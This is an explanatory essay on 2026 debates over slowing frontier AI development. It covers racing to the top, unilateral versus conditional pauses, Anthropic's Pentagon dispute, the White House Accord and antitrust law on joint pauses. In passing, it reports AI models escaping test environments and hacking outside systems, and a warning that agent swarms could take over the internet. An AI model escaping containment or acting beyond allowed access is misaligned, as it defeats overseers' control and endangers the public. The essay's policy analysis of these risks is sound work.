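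Bad practices can spread the same way. Williams and Freund worried in early 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones. The July index is consistent with that fear, but it can't show who copied whom. OpenAI, for example, had adopted its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's revision.

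Amodei admits that, under this theory, a company that stays ahead to influence its rivals also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission, and that its record validates the strategy overall.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He says it is racing to build superintelligence so that it can influence how others build it. This might be worthwhile if the safety practices at "the top" were good enough, but he thinks they are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that a company can lead on safety without having the strongest model, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore get some of the benefit from second place while doing less to speed up the field.

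Mowshowitz likes the hiring effect but thinks it can mislead companies. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so she may praise a practice she hardly cares about. The company she turns down then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still expects the results to be good in most cases.

The two men differ mainly about how much danger good practice can remove. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small if they choose well. If he is right, speeding up somewhat to spread good habits is worthwhile. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, better habits will not be enough, and the time lost by speeding up matters more. The race to the top may also work better for practices that rivals can copy without losing their place, such as running a test or publishing a report, than for pauses, which would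 slow them down.

### Should a worried company stop alone?

Late in 2026, people who agreed that AI was extremely dangerous argued over what a worried company should do. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with an essay called *Against SURA*, in which SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander uses the name for the view that companies worried about alignment must stop even if their rivals won't, that worried employees should resign even from safety jobs, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

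Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it will probably not happen. Humanity would then have to survive under Plan C, in which the more careful companies stay ahead for as long as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and use the time their lead gives them to make one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, they will not have that lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander's main complaint is that people who demand a unilateral stop are sacrificing Plan C for the sake of Plan A. Alexander thinks their demands make even Plan A less likely.

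Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, supports him in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). Precautions such as extra monitoring take money and time, so a company can take them only if it has a lead. If the leaders paused, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

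Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may fail and that the world needs a fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that calls to stop harm the fallback much, and he expects reasonable ones to help both plans. He also thinks resignations clearly succeed in raising the alarm, and the response to Jacob Coxon's post supports this. Some critics go further and hold that building something that might kill everyone is wrong, no matter what rivals are doing or who would otherwise lead.

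Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause to attack. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others do not follow. A company acting alone can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. If nobody follows, the company loses some time but not necessarily its place at the frontier.

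Irving also disputes that a conditional pledge is always easier to obtain than a plain pause. A company that promises to stop if others do must later judge from ambiguous evidence whether they have, and companies seldom act on that kind of evidence. A company that simply stops doesn't have to make that judgement until it decides whether to resume. Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training until at least January 2027 is a modest example of a plain pause, since the company continues its other work and can resume pre-training later.

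Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares it with the openly nationalist argument that America must build powerful AI before its enemies do. He thinks the two plans amount to the same thing despite their very different tones, since in each a group that considers itself good races to get ahead of people it considers bad. He borrows an idea from Alexander's own earlier writing, that honest debate works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin considers racing more like violence, because a group that is wrong about its own goodness can race just as fast.

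Alexander answered that he too wanted to bargain. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most worried companies. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to arrange it.

Plan C would be hard to carry out, even for people who share its goals. The careful companies would have to recognise the last safe moment to stop, which requires the same judgement that Anthropic found increasingly subjective. They would also have little time, because only about four months separated the ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data. If the careful companies held a lead of that size, they would have at most four months for safety work, and the alliance would have to start on schedule.

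In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a rule applied to all companies would. Irving's version of a unilateral pause limits the company's loss by ending if nobody follows. It would work best if the company said in advance how long it would wait and what would count as following.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also hold back alone by refusing military work, and in 2026 the American government punished Anthropic for doing so. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later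 court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic released its weaker scaling policy, and gave him three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government also told other federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with it.

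Anthropic sued in two courts over its designation as a supply chain risk and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it disliked the terms but could not use the dispute to punish Anthropic across the rest of its business.

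On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about its use of a separate 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Stanciuc (2026) explains the majority's reasons in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users had asked for. The company and the department had also argued over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company favours more regulation of AI.

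This case shows how a safety measure can look like a defect to a customer. People who fear misuse want a model that refuses some instructions, while a commander wants one that never refuses a lawful order. In models of repeated competition, companies hold back from a race because someone will punish them if they don't, but here the company that held back was punished.

The Pentagon found another supplier after Anthropic refused. On the evening of February 27, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply its models for the department's classified network. Other contractors had likewise taken over Google's work on Project Maven. But OpenAI said its agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, so Anthropic's stand may have influenced the terms OpenAI asked for.

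Anthropic could afford to lose the department as a customer. It was still taking in billions of dollars a month after the department ordered its products removed. A pause in training would probably hurt it far more, because it would affect every customer and give rivals time to pull ahead technically. The dispute is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will give up some sales on principle than that it would let rivals overtake it.

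Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. If the ruling stands, a company that considers restricting military use of its models will have to expect to lose both the Pentagon and its contractors as customers.

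## Pledges to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and its place at the frontier to rivals that carry on. A conditional pledge can remove that risk because it binds nobody until enough others have joined. Similarly, backers on many crowdfunding sites promise money to a project but pay only if the promises reach a target.

### How a conditional pledge works

In the first table for companies A and B, each got 3 if both showed restraint and 1 if both raced. If only one showed restraint, it got 0 and its rival got 5. Now suppose each can sign a pledge of restraint that takes effect only if both sign. If either refuses, both race.

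| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A refuses | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Company A gains by signing the pledge if company B also signs, and loses nothing by signing if B refuses. Neither company can end up holding back while the other races.

However, the table assumes that both companies keep their word. Once the pledge is in force, A could still get 5 instead of 3 by racing in secret. The pledge protects a company that fears being left behind, but stopping one that wants to get ahead requires a penalty, or detection quick enough for its rival to respond.

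Pledges hold more easily in the assurance game, because each company does better under joint restraint than by racing alone. A has no reason to cheat if it is confident enough that B isn't cheating (at least two-thirds confident, with the payoffs used earlier). Conditional pledges therefore suit companies that all believe racing is dangerous. Public talk of risk is one way for them to reach that belief and learn that their rivals share it.

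A pledge among several companies needs a threshold for how many must sign before it takes effect. Suppose each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of signing. If all five must sign, the chance that the pledge takes effect is only 33%. If four are enough, the chance rises to 74%, but the fifth company can then race while the others hold back, and each company may hope to be the one that doesn't sign. The 2023 pause letter called for a pause by all key actors, which is the hardest threshold to reach.

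The companies must also agree on what triggers the pledge and what ends it. The trigger could be the last required signature, a date, or a model acquiring a dangerous ability. Companies may sign more readily if that ability still seems far off. But they will later have to agree on whether a model has it, which Anthropic found hard to judge even for its own models.

Finally, each company needs a way to check on the others. Anthropic's conditional statement depends on what other developers verifiably do, not on what they sign. If every company set this condition, all of them could be sincere and still wait forever for another to go first. A pledge that takes effect with the last required signature avoids this problem because it binds everyone at once.

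### Could researchers stop work together?

A 2026 proposal applied the same idea to researchers, who would stop work only if enough of their colleagues did too. Such a stoppage would not require a chief executive's consent and could cover several companies at once.

The threshold would be hard to choose. Suppose the stoppage begins once 500 researchers have signed, and 400 of them work at Anthropic. The stoppage would mostly slow Anthropic, and less worried companies would catch up. A separate threshold for each company would prevent this, but then the company with the least worried staff could block the whole plan.

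A researcher who signs a public list also reveals her views to her employer before she knows whether anyone will join her. An outsider could keep the names secret until the list reached its threshold, but signatories would have to trust the outsider to count honestly. Even after the list reached its threshold, each signatory could stay at work and let the others strike.

AI has also changed how much a stoppage would achieve. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so managers could keep some projects going with fewer people. But suddenly losing many of the people who choose the goals would do more damage than losing them one by one.

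### What the employees asked for

More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which is the best evidence of how many researchers might make a stronger commitment. The signers said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

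None of the signatories promised to act if others did. They wanted the US government to support tools for pacing, which would only give industry and governments the option to slow down later, so someone could sign and still oppose slowing down that year.

Employees also took little risk in signing it if their bosses had signed. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many people would defy their employers, though they are better evidence that concern reached senior people in several competing companies.

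Schulman, the signatory who valued common knowledge, also hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had given a reason not to wait for politicians. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI had advanced from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies.

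### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would give embedded evaluators ongoing access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

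Anthropic committed only to the first step, and did so without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators don't slow research, but they could later show whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination in the second step is "legally challenging" and would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. The third step depends on states.

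He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

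This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted time to write shared safety rules and set up outside audits, and weak models would not have prevented that work. More than three years later, the employees who signed the July statement said the world still lacked the tools for slowing down.

According to *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's proposals (Parekh, 2026), Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all endorsed the September essay within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented. The quick endorsements were useful because each of the four men now knew that the others had publicly backed a slower pace. But they had not agreed to a particular limit. Amodei had floated two methods, limiting the compute used for capabilities research and blocking models that pass a capability threshold without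 matching safeguards, and had not yet chosen between them.

Their earlier conduct gives some idea of how seriously to take the endorsements. Hassabis had said in January that he thought he would support a pause if all his rivals joined, so his endorsement was consistent with that. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and incorporated xAI in the same month.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

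1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also supposed to ensure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
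4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

At the White House in 2023, companies promised to test models before release. The accord goes further in that its controls begin during training. This matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments.

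None of the accord's four layers limits the speed of AI development, which may be why Huang could sign it only 17 days after opposing Amodei's call for a slower pace. The pledge is also unconditional. The companies accepted the measures whether or not Congress makes them law, and no company's promise depends on what another does.

Amodei later wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. This is a generous reading, because an auditor who visits occasionally could satisfy the third layer without an employee's access. The promise to meet regularly and set common standards may prove more useful, because it gives the companies an occasion to discuss restraint, as far as competition law allows.

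The participants disagreed about what should follow. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", as reported in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei used the same words. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

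### From a plan to a draft law

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He listed measures that Anthropic had already taken as first steps towards these principles. The table pairs each principle with the closest of these measures, following Parekh's account of the essay.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
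|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release or a training run | A halt to general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
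| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model may help improve the next one | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Pre-training of the next model postponed from November to at least January |

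The speed limit is the most direct restraint on recursive self-improvement in any of the 2026 proposals, and its effect depends on how often a company trains new models. If a company trains a stronger model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps each new model out of capabilities research for about 16% of that time. A 60-day wait would keep it out for two-thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait for all of it. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so even the longest wait would not stop AI from helping to build AI.

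Anthropic's version also allows work on safety and security during the 14 days. This is sensible, but the boundary is hard to draw, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at research. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and which models advance the frontier.

Amodei has now chosen capability thresholds over limits on compute. Under thresholds, a company could get a blocked model approved by making it safer, whereas a limit on compute would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. Parekh (2026), in the second part of his *AI* post, calls the result close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even if no danger was imminent. He considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

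Officials could also abuse the power to block training. The Pentagon had already used a supply-chain security law against Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, and this power could let officials put even more pressure on a company the government disliked. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, though it would restrain officials only if courts enforced it.

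He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The five principles are not binding until they become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, but the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

Altman and Brockman published their proposal for shared limits on AI's capability hours after Amodei's essay. Companies would raise the limits only as they proved that their safeguards worked. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman named no role for government. A shared limit could become a conditional pledge if companies agreed on a number and on who had to join. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on the need for common limits but disagree about who should enforce them.

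### Who should slow whom?

Sacks has challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for government. The challenge has some force, since no law requires Anthropic to train its next model in any particular month. If an executive calls the pace reckless but keeps up with it, people may suspect that he mainly wants rules for his rivals. Anthropic's measures in November partly answer the challenge, because the company took them alone.

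But Sacks ignores the difference between what one company can do alone and what only a group can do. As Gan's model illustrates, a company that slows down alone removes much less risk than a common rule would. An executive can therefore be sincere in slowing down a little while asking for a law that would slow everyone more. Sacks's argument also makes government look unnecessary, even though the companies say that competition law may stop them from coordinating without government involvement.

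The political communication scholar Dave Karpf has asked who should decide the pace of AI. If the heads of a few companies set it, they decide how soon the public gets new medicines and how much risk it bears. Six companies and a president settled the accord without a vote in Congress. Amodei agrees that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and counts time for public debate as one benefit of pacing. His proposed agency would move some decisions from executives to officials whom voters can hold to account indirectly, which a private pledge would not do even if it slowed research just as much.

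However, this objection applies equally to moving fast. A company that trains a more capable model also makes a decision for everyone else without a public vote.

Others think pacing is too weak. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Team Human, a public campaign launched in autumn 2026, demands an international agreement to slow AI down. People who want a full stop can point out that if nobody learns to control a dangerous system in the time gained, pacing only delays it. An agreed stop may also be easier to define, since companies would not have to measure one another's rate of progress.

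Amodei replies that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Much therefore depends on whether a year or two of extra research would be enough to solve alignment. Someone who expects alignment to take decades will see little value in the extra time. Amodei's promise to stop also depends on Anthropic's own judgement, which the company would have to reach against its commercial interest.

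### What has changed since September

Anthropic has made the clearest changes. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company wants other AI companies to delay too. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company was holding itself to a "higher standard of safety" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

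A six-week delay is a real concession in a close race. It equals about a third of the spread among the ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data, and Amodei says the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is small beside the benefit he hopes for, since Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain one extra year. In September he warned that a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is at most a quarter of that time.

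How much a postponed start slows research also depends partly on what the staff do during the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. These moves are stronger evidence of restraint than the postponement, because those people are no longer preparing the next training run.

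The company has also put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said the extra time was for this kind of work.

The halt to general releases is harder to assess. It reduces the chance that customers misuse a new model, but Anthropic can still train and use models internally. It may also make pacing harder for the industry, because rivals learn about one another's progress partly from released models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can break down when progress stays hidden for too long.

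OpenAI's conduct has been mixed. It paused training of its most capable models in September, and Altman said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet on September 29, 17 days after endorsing a slower pace, he presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu adds that, on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The launch did not break any promise, since new products don't necessarily involve stronger models, but it gave more independence to systems that the company was struggling to contain.

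OpenAI disclosed its training pause in the November 30 essay. If its rivals first learned of the pause then, the pause could not have met their conditions for slowing down during the previous two months. A company that wants others to match its restraint has to announce that restraint while they still have time to respond.

Spending has not fallen. Anthropic's reported purchase and lease obligations rose by more than $5 billion between two filings in early November, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking new money from investors in late September. These sums show that neither company was planning for a smaller business, but they don't prove that either intends to race, because companies also need compute to serve customers and do safety research. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to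 cost much.

No measurement yet shows a slowdown. Eight weeks after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first called for the industry to slow down, METR published an estimate showing that the company's progress was still speeding up when he made that call. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out the contrast. The estimate came too early to show any effect of the November measures, and it partly reflects work that began before the September essay.

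Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He says the delay could run past January, depending on the company's own work on security and alignment. A rival that also slowed down would therefore have no assurance that Anthropic would wait longer in return.

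## Whether competing companies may lawfully agree to slow down

A company that decides by itself to delay its next model breaks no competition law, but an agreement among rivals to delay may be illegal, however good the reason for it. Members of a cartel typically agree to produce less so that they can charge more. AI companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly would similarly give customers less than competition would have, and each could earn money from its existing model for longer before paying to train the next.

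### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

American courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". These usually include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. A plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the court won't consider the reasons for it. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. Most American antitrust cases are decided under the rule of reason, according to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety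 Risks*.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. A private plaintiff who wins damages collects three times the loss. If ten million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $360 million for a loss of $120 million.

### Could a joint pause survive in court?

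Felstead, an antitrust researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, returned to the question on the legal site Lawfare after Anthropic raised the possibility of a verified pause in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under this scheme, companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

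Felstead thinks a contract between competing companies to slow down could count as a limit on output, which courts would condemn outright. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that such limits are "ordinarily condemned" because they so often harm competition. The agreement in that case limited how many college football games could appear on television. Because a sports league cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some things, the Court weighed the agreement's effects instead of condemning it outright, but still struck it down. AI companies can't easily use this exception, since they already sell models without agreeing on a pace.

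In his longer paper, Felstead also cites the case as support for a second exception, for arrangements that courts have little experience with. But the Court said that its decision did not rest on inexperience. It had written in earlier cases, however, including *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), that judges should know a practice well before condemning it outright. A pause triggered by a failed safety test would be new to judges, so outright condemnation is a serious risk but not a certainty.

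Even if a court weighed the effects of a pause, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that Congress had already decided to protect competition, so a defendant cannot argue in court that competition is unsafe.

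Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. The second reason is weak, because most people killed when a badly designed bridge collapses are not the engineer's clients either, and the Court still rejected the defence. The scale of the danger is a better argument, but a judge would have to depart from the Court's 1978 reasoning to accept it.

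The Court left some room for rules that help competition work. An AI company could argue that customers can't tell which models are safe and that common tests let them compare. That argument supports shared standards much better than an agreement to slow down.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how far competitors may lawfully cooperate on AI safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from a panel of experts. One thought that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) arguably stops agencies and courts from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits, and feared that allowing this would lead them to consider many other social goals as well. Others thought that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation on safety.

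Felstead's most important point is that a joint pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish defection, but each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

### From acting alone to an agreed speed limit

The options below run from least to most legally risky. The ranking of pauses follows Felstead, and the entries on lobbying and standards are based on Supreme Court decisions.

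| Option | Likely treatment in court | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | No agreement, so section 1 does not apply | Very low |
| Joint lobbying for a law | Outside the Sherman Act unless it is a sham | Very low |
| Shared safety standards and tests | Rule of reason | Low if the standards leave prices and pace alone |
| Pauses triggered by a shared auditor | Unclear, with an argument for the rule of reason | Substantial |
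| An agreed pause or speed limit | Possibly outright condemnation | High |

A company acting alone may watch its rivals and copy them. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour alone is not enough to show a conspiracy. If Anthropic delays a training run and OpenAI independently decides to do the same, section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply.

A public offer to slow down if others do carries more legal risk than the unconditional pause that Geoffrey Irving favours. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to stop a price war. The FTC relied on a separate law against unfair competition, which did not require it to prove that the rival had agreed, and Valassis settled. A conditional pledge also becomes an agreement as soon as enough companies sign.

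Companies may lobby together, even for laws that would limit competition. The Supreme Court established this in *Noerr* (1961), after railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* is lobbying of this kind because it asked the US government for help.

Standards are riskier, since companies can use safety as a pretext. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a private standards body to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code, and the Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust liability. A rule that every company must test models for help with making pathogens would probably be easy to defend, but a cap on how much models could improve each quarter would be an agreement to slow down, even if companies called it a standard.

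In the version with a shared auditor, each company signs its own contract with the auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails the auditor's tests. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement because an outsider applies objective tests. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

### Subscribers sue over the September statements

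On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes Grok. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

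*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built from public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of September 12 as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

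The September endorsements made the companies' worries common knowledge, but they also gave the plaintiffs their evidence. To avoid another lawsuit, a lawyer might advise executives to say less about the pace of AI development, though they could still talk freely about its dangers.

The plaintiffs have a difficult case. Nobody named a particular limit in September, so it is unclear what the companies agreed to do. Subscribers must also show that they lost something, and no measurement yet shows a slowdown. Lehane's statement is probably their best evidence, because it points to private contacts, though joint work on safety tests could be lawful. Even a weak case can discourage companies, since defending it may take years.

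### Legal shelters

The easiest protection to ask for is a Justice Department review letter. A company describes a plan before carrying it out, and the department replies that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter does not promise immunity or stop states or customers from suing. Felstead noted in 2025 that frontier companies had apparently not requested one, perhaps because they feared an unclear answer. But a company that says the law prevents it from coordinating could request a letter to learn the department's position on its plan.

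Guidelines would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration among competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. Under these guidelines, the agencies presumed a collaboration was lawful if its members held no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three comparable independent efforts remained. A pact among all the leading AI companies would probably have failed both tests. The two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked them to presume that genuine joint AI research helps competition. In November, several experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel still thought guidance would be useful.

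The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by having courts judge contracts for joint ventures under the rule of reason instead of condemning them outright. Companies that also notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the earlier example. Felstead thinks joint safety tests would qualify but pauses might not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of products. That clause clearly covers a delayed release, but it fits a pause in training less well, because training a model is not selling it. Another clause, which he doesn't quote, excludes most restrictions on members' other research, so his doubt about pauses is well founded for training as well as for releases. He proposes amending the act to allow temporary pauses with narrow safety triggers.

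Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for the national defence, and companies that follow such an agreement gain a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The president must first find a threat to the national defence, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The federal government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. To use it to slow AI, President Trump would have to decide that a slowdown serves the national defence, after arguing for months that one helps China.

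Congress could also write a new exemption. The Law Reform Institute based a draft bill on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The bill would exempt "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk", while letting the agencies seek injunctions against anticompetitive conduct. This would help companies warn each other about a dangerous model. But a promise to train more slowly is neither information nor assistance, so exempting one would probably require broader wording. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted one by the time the subscribers sued.

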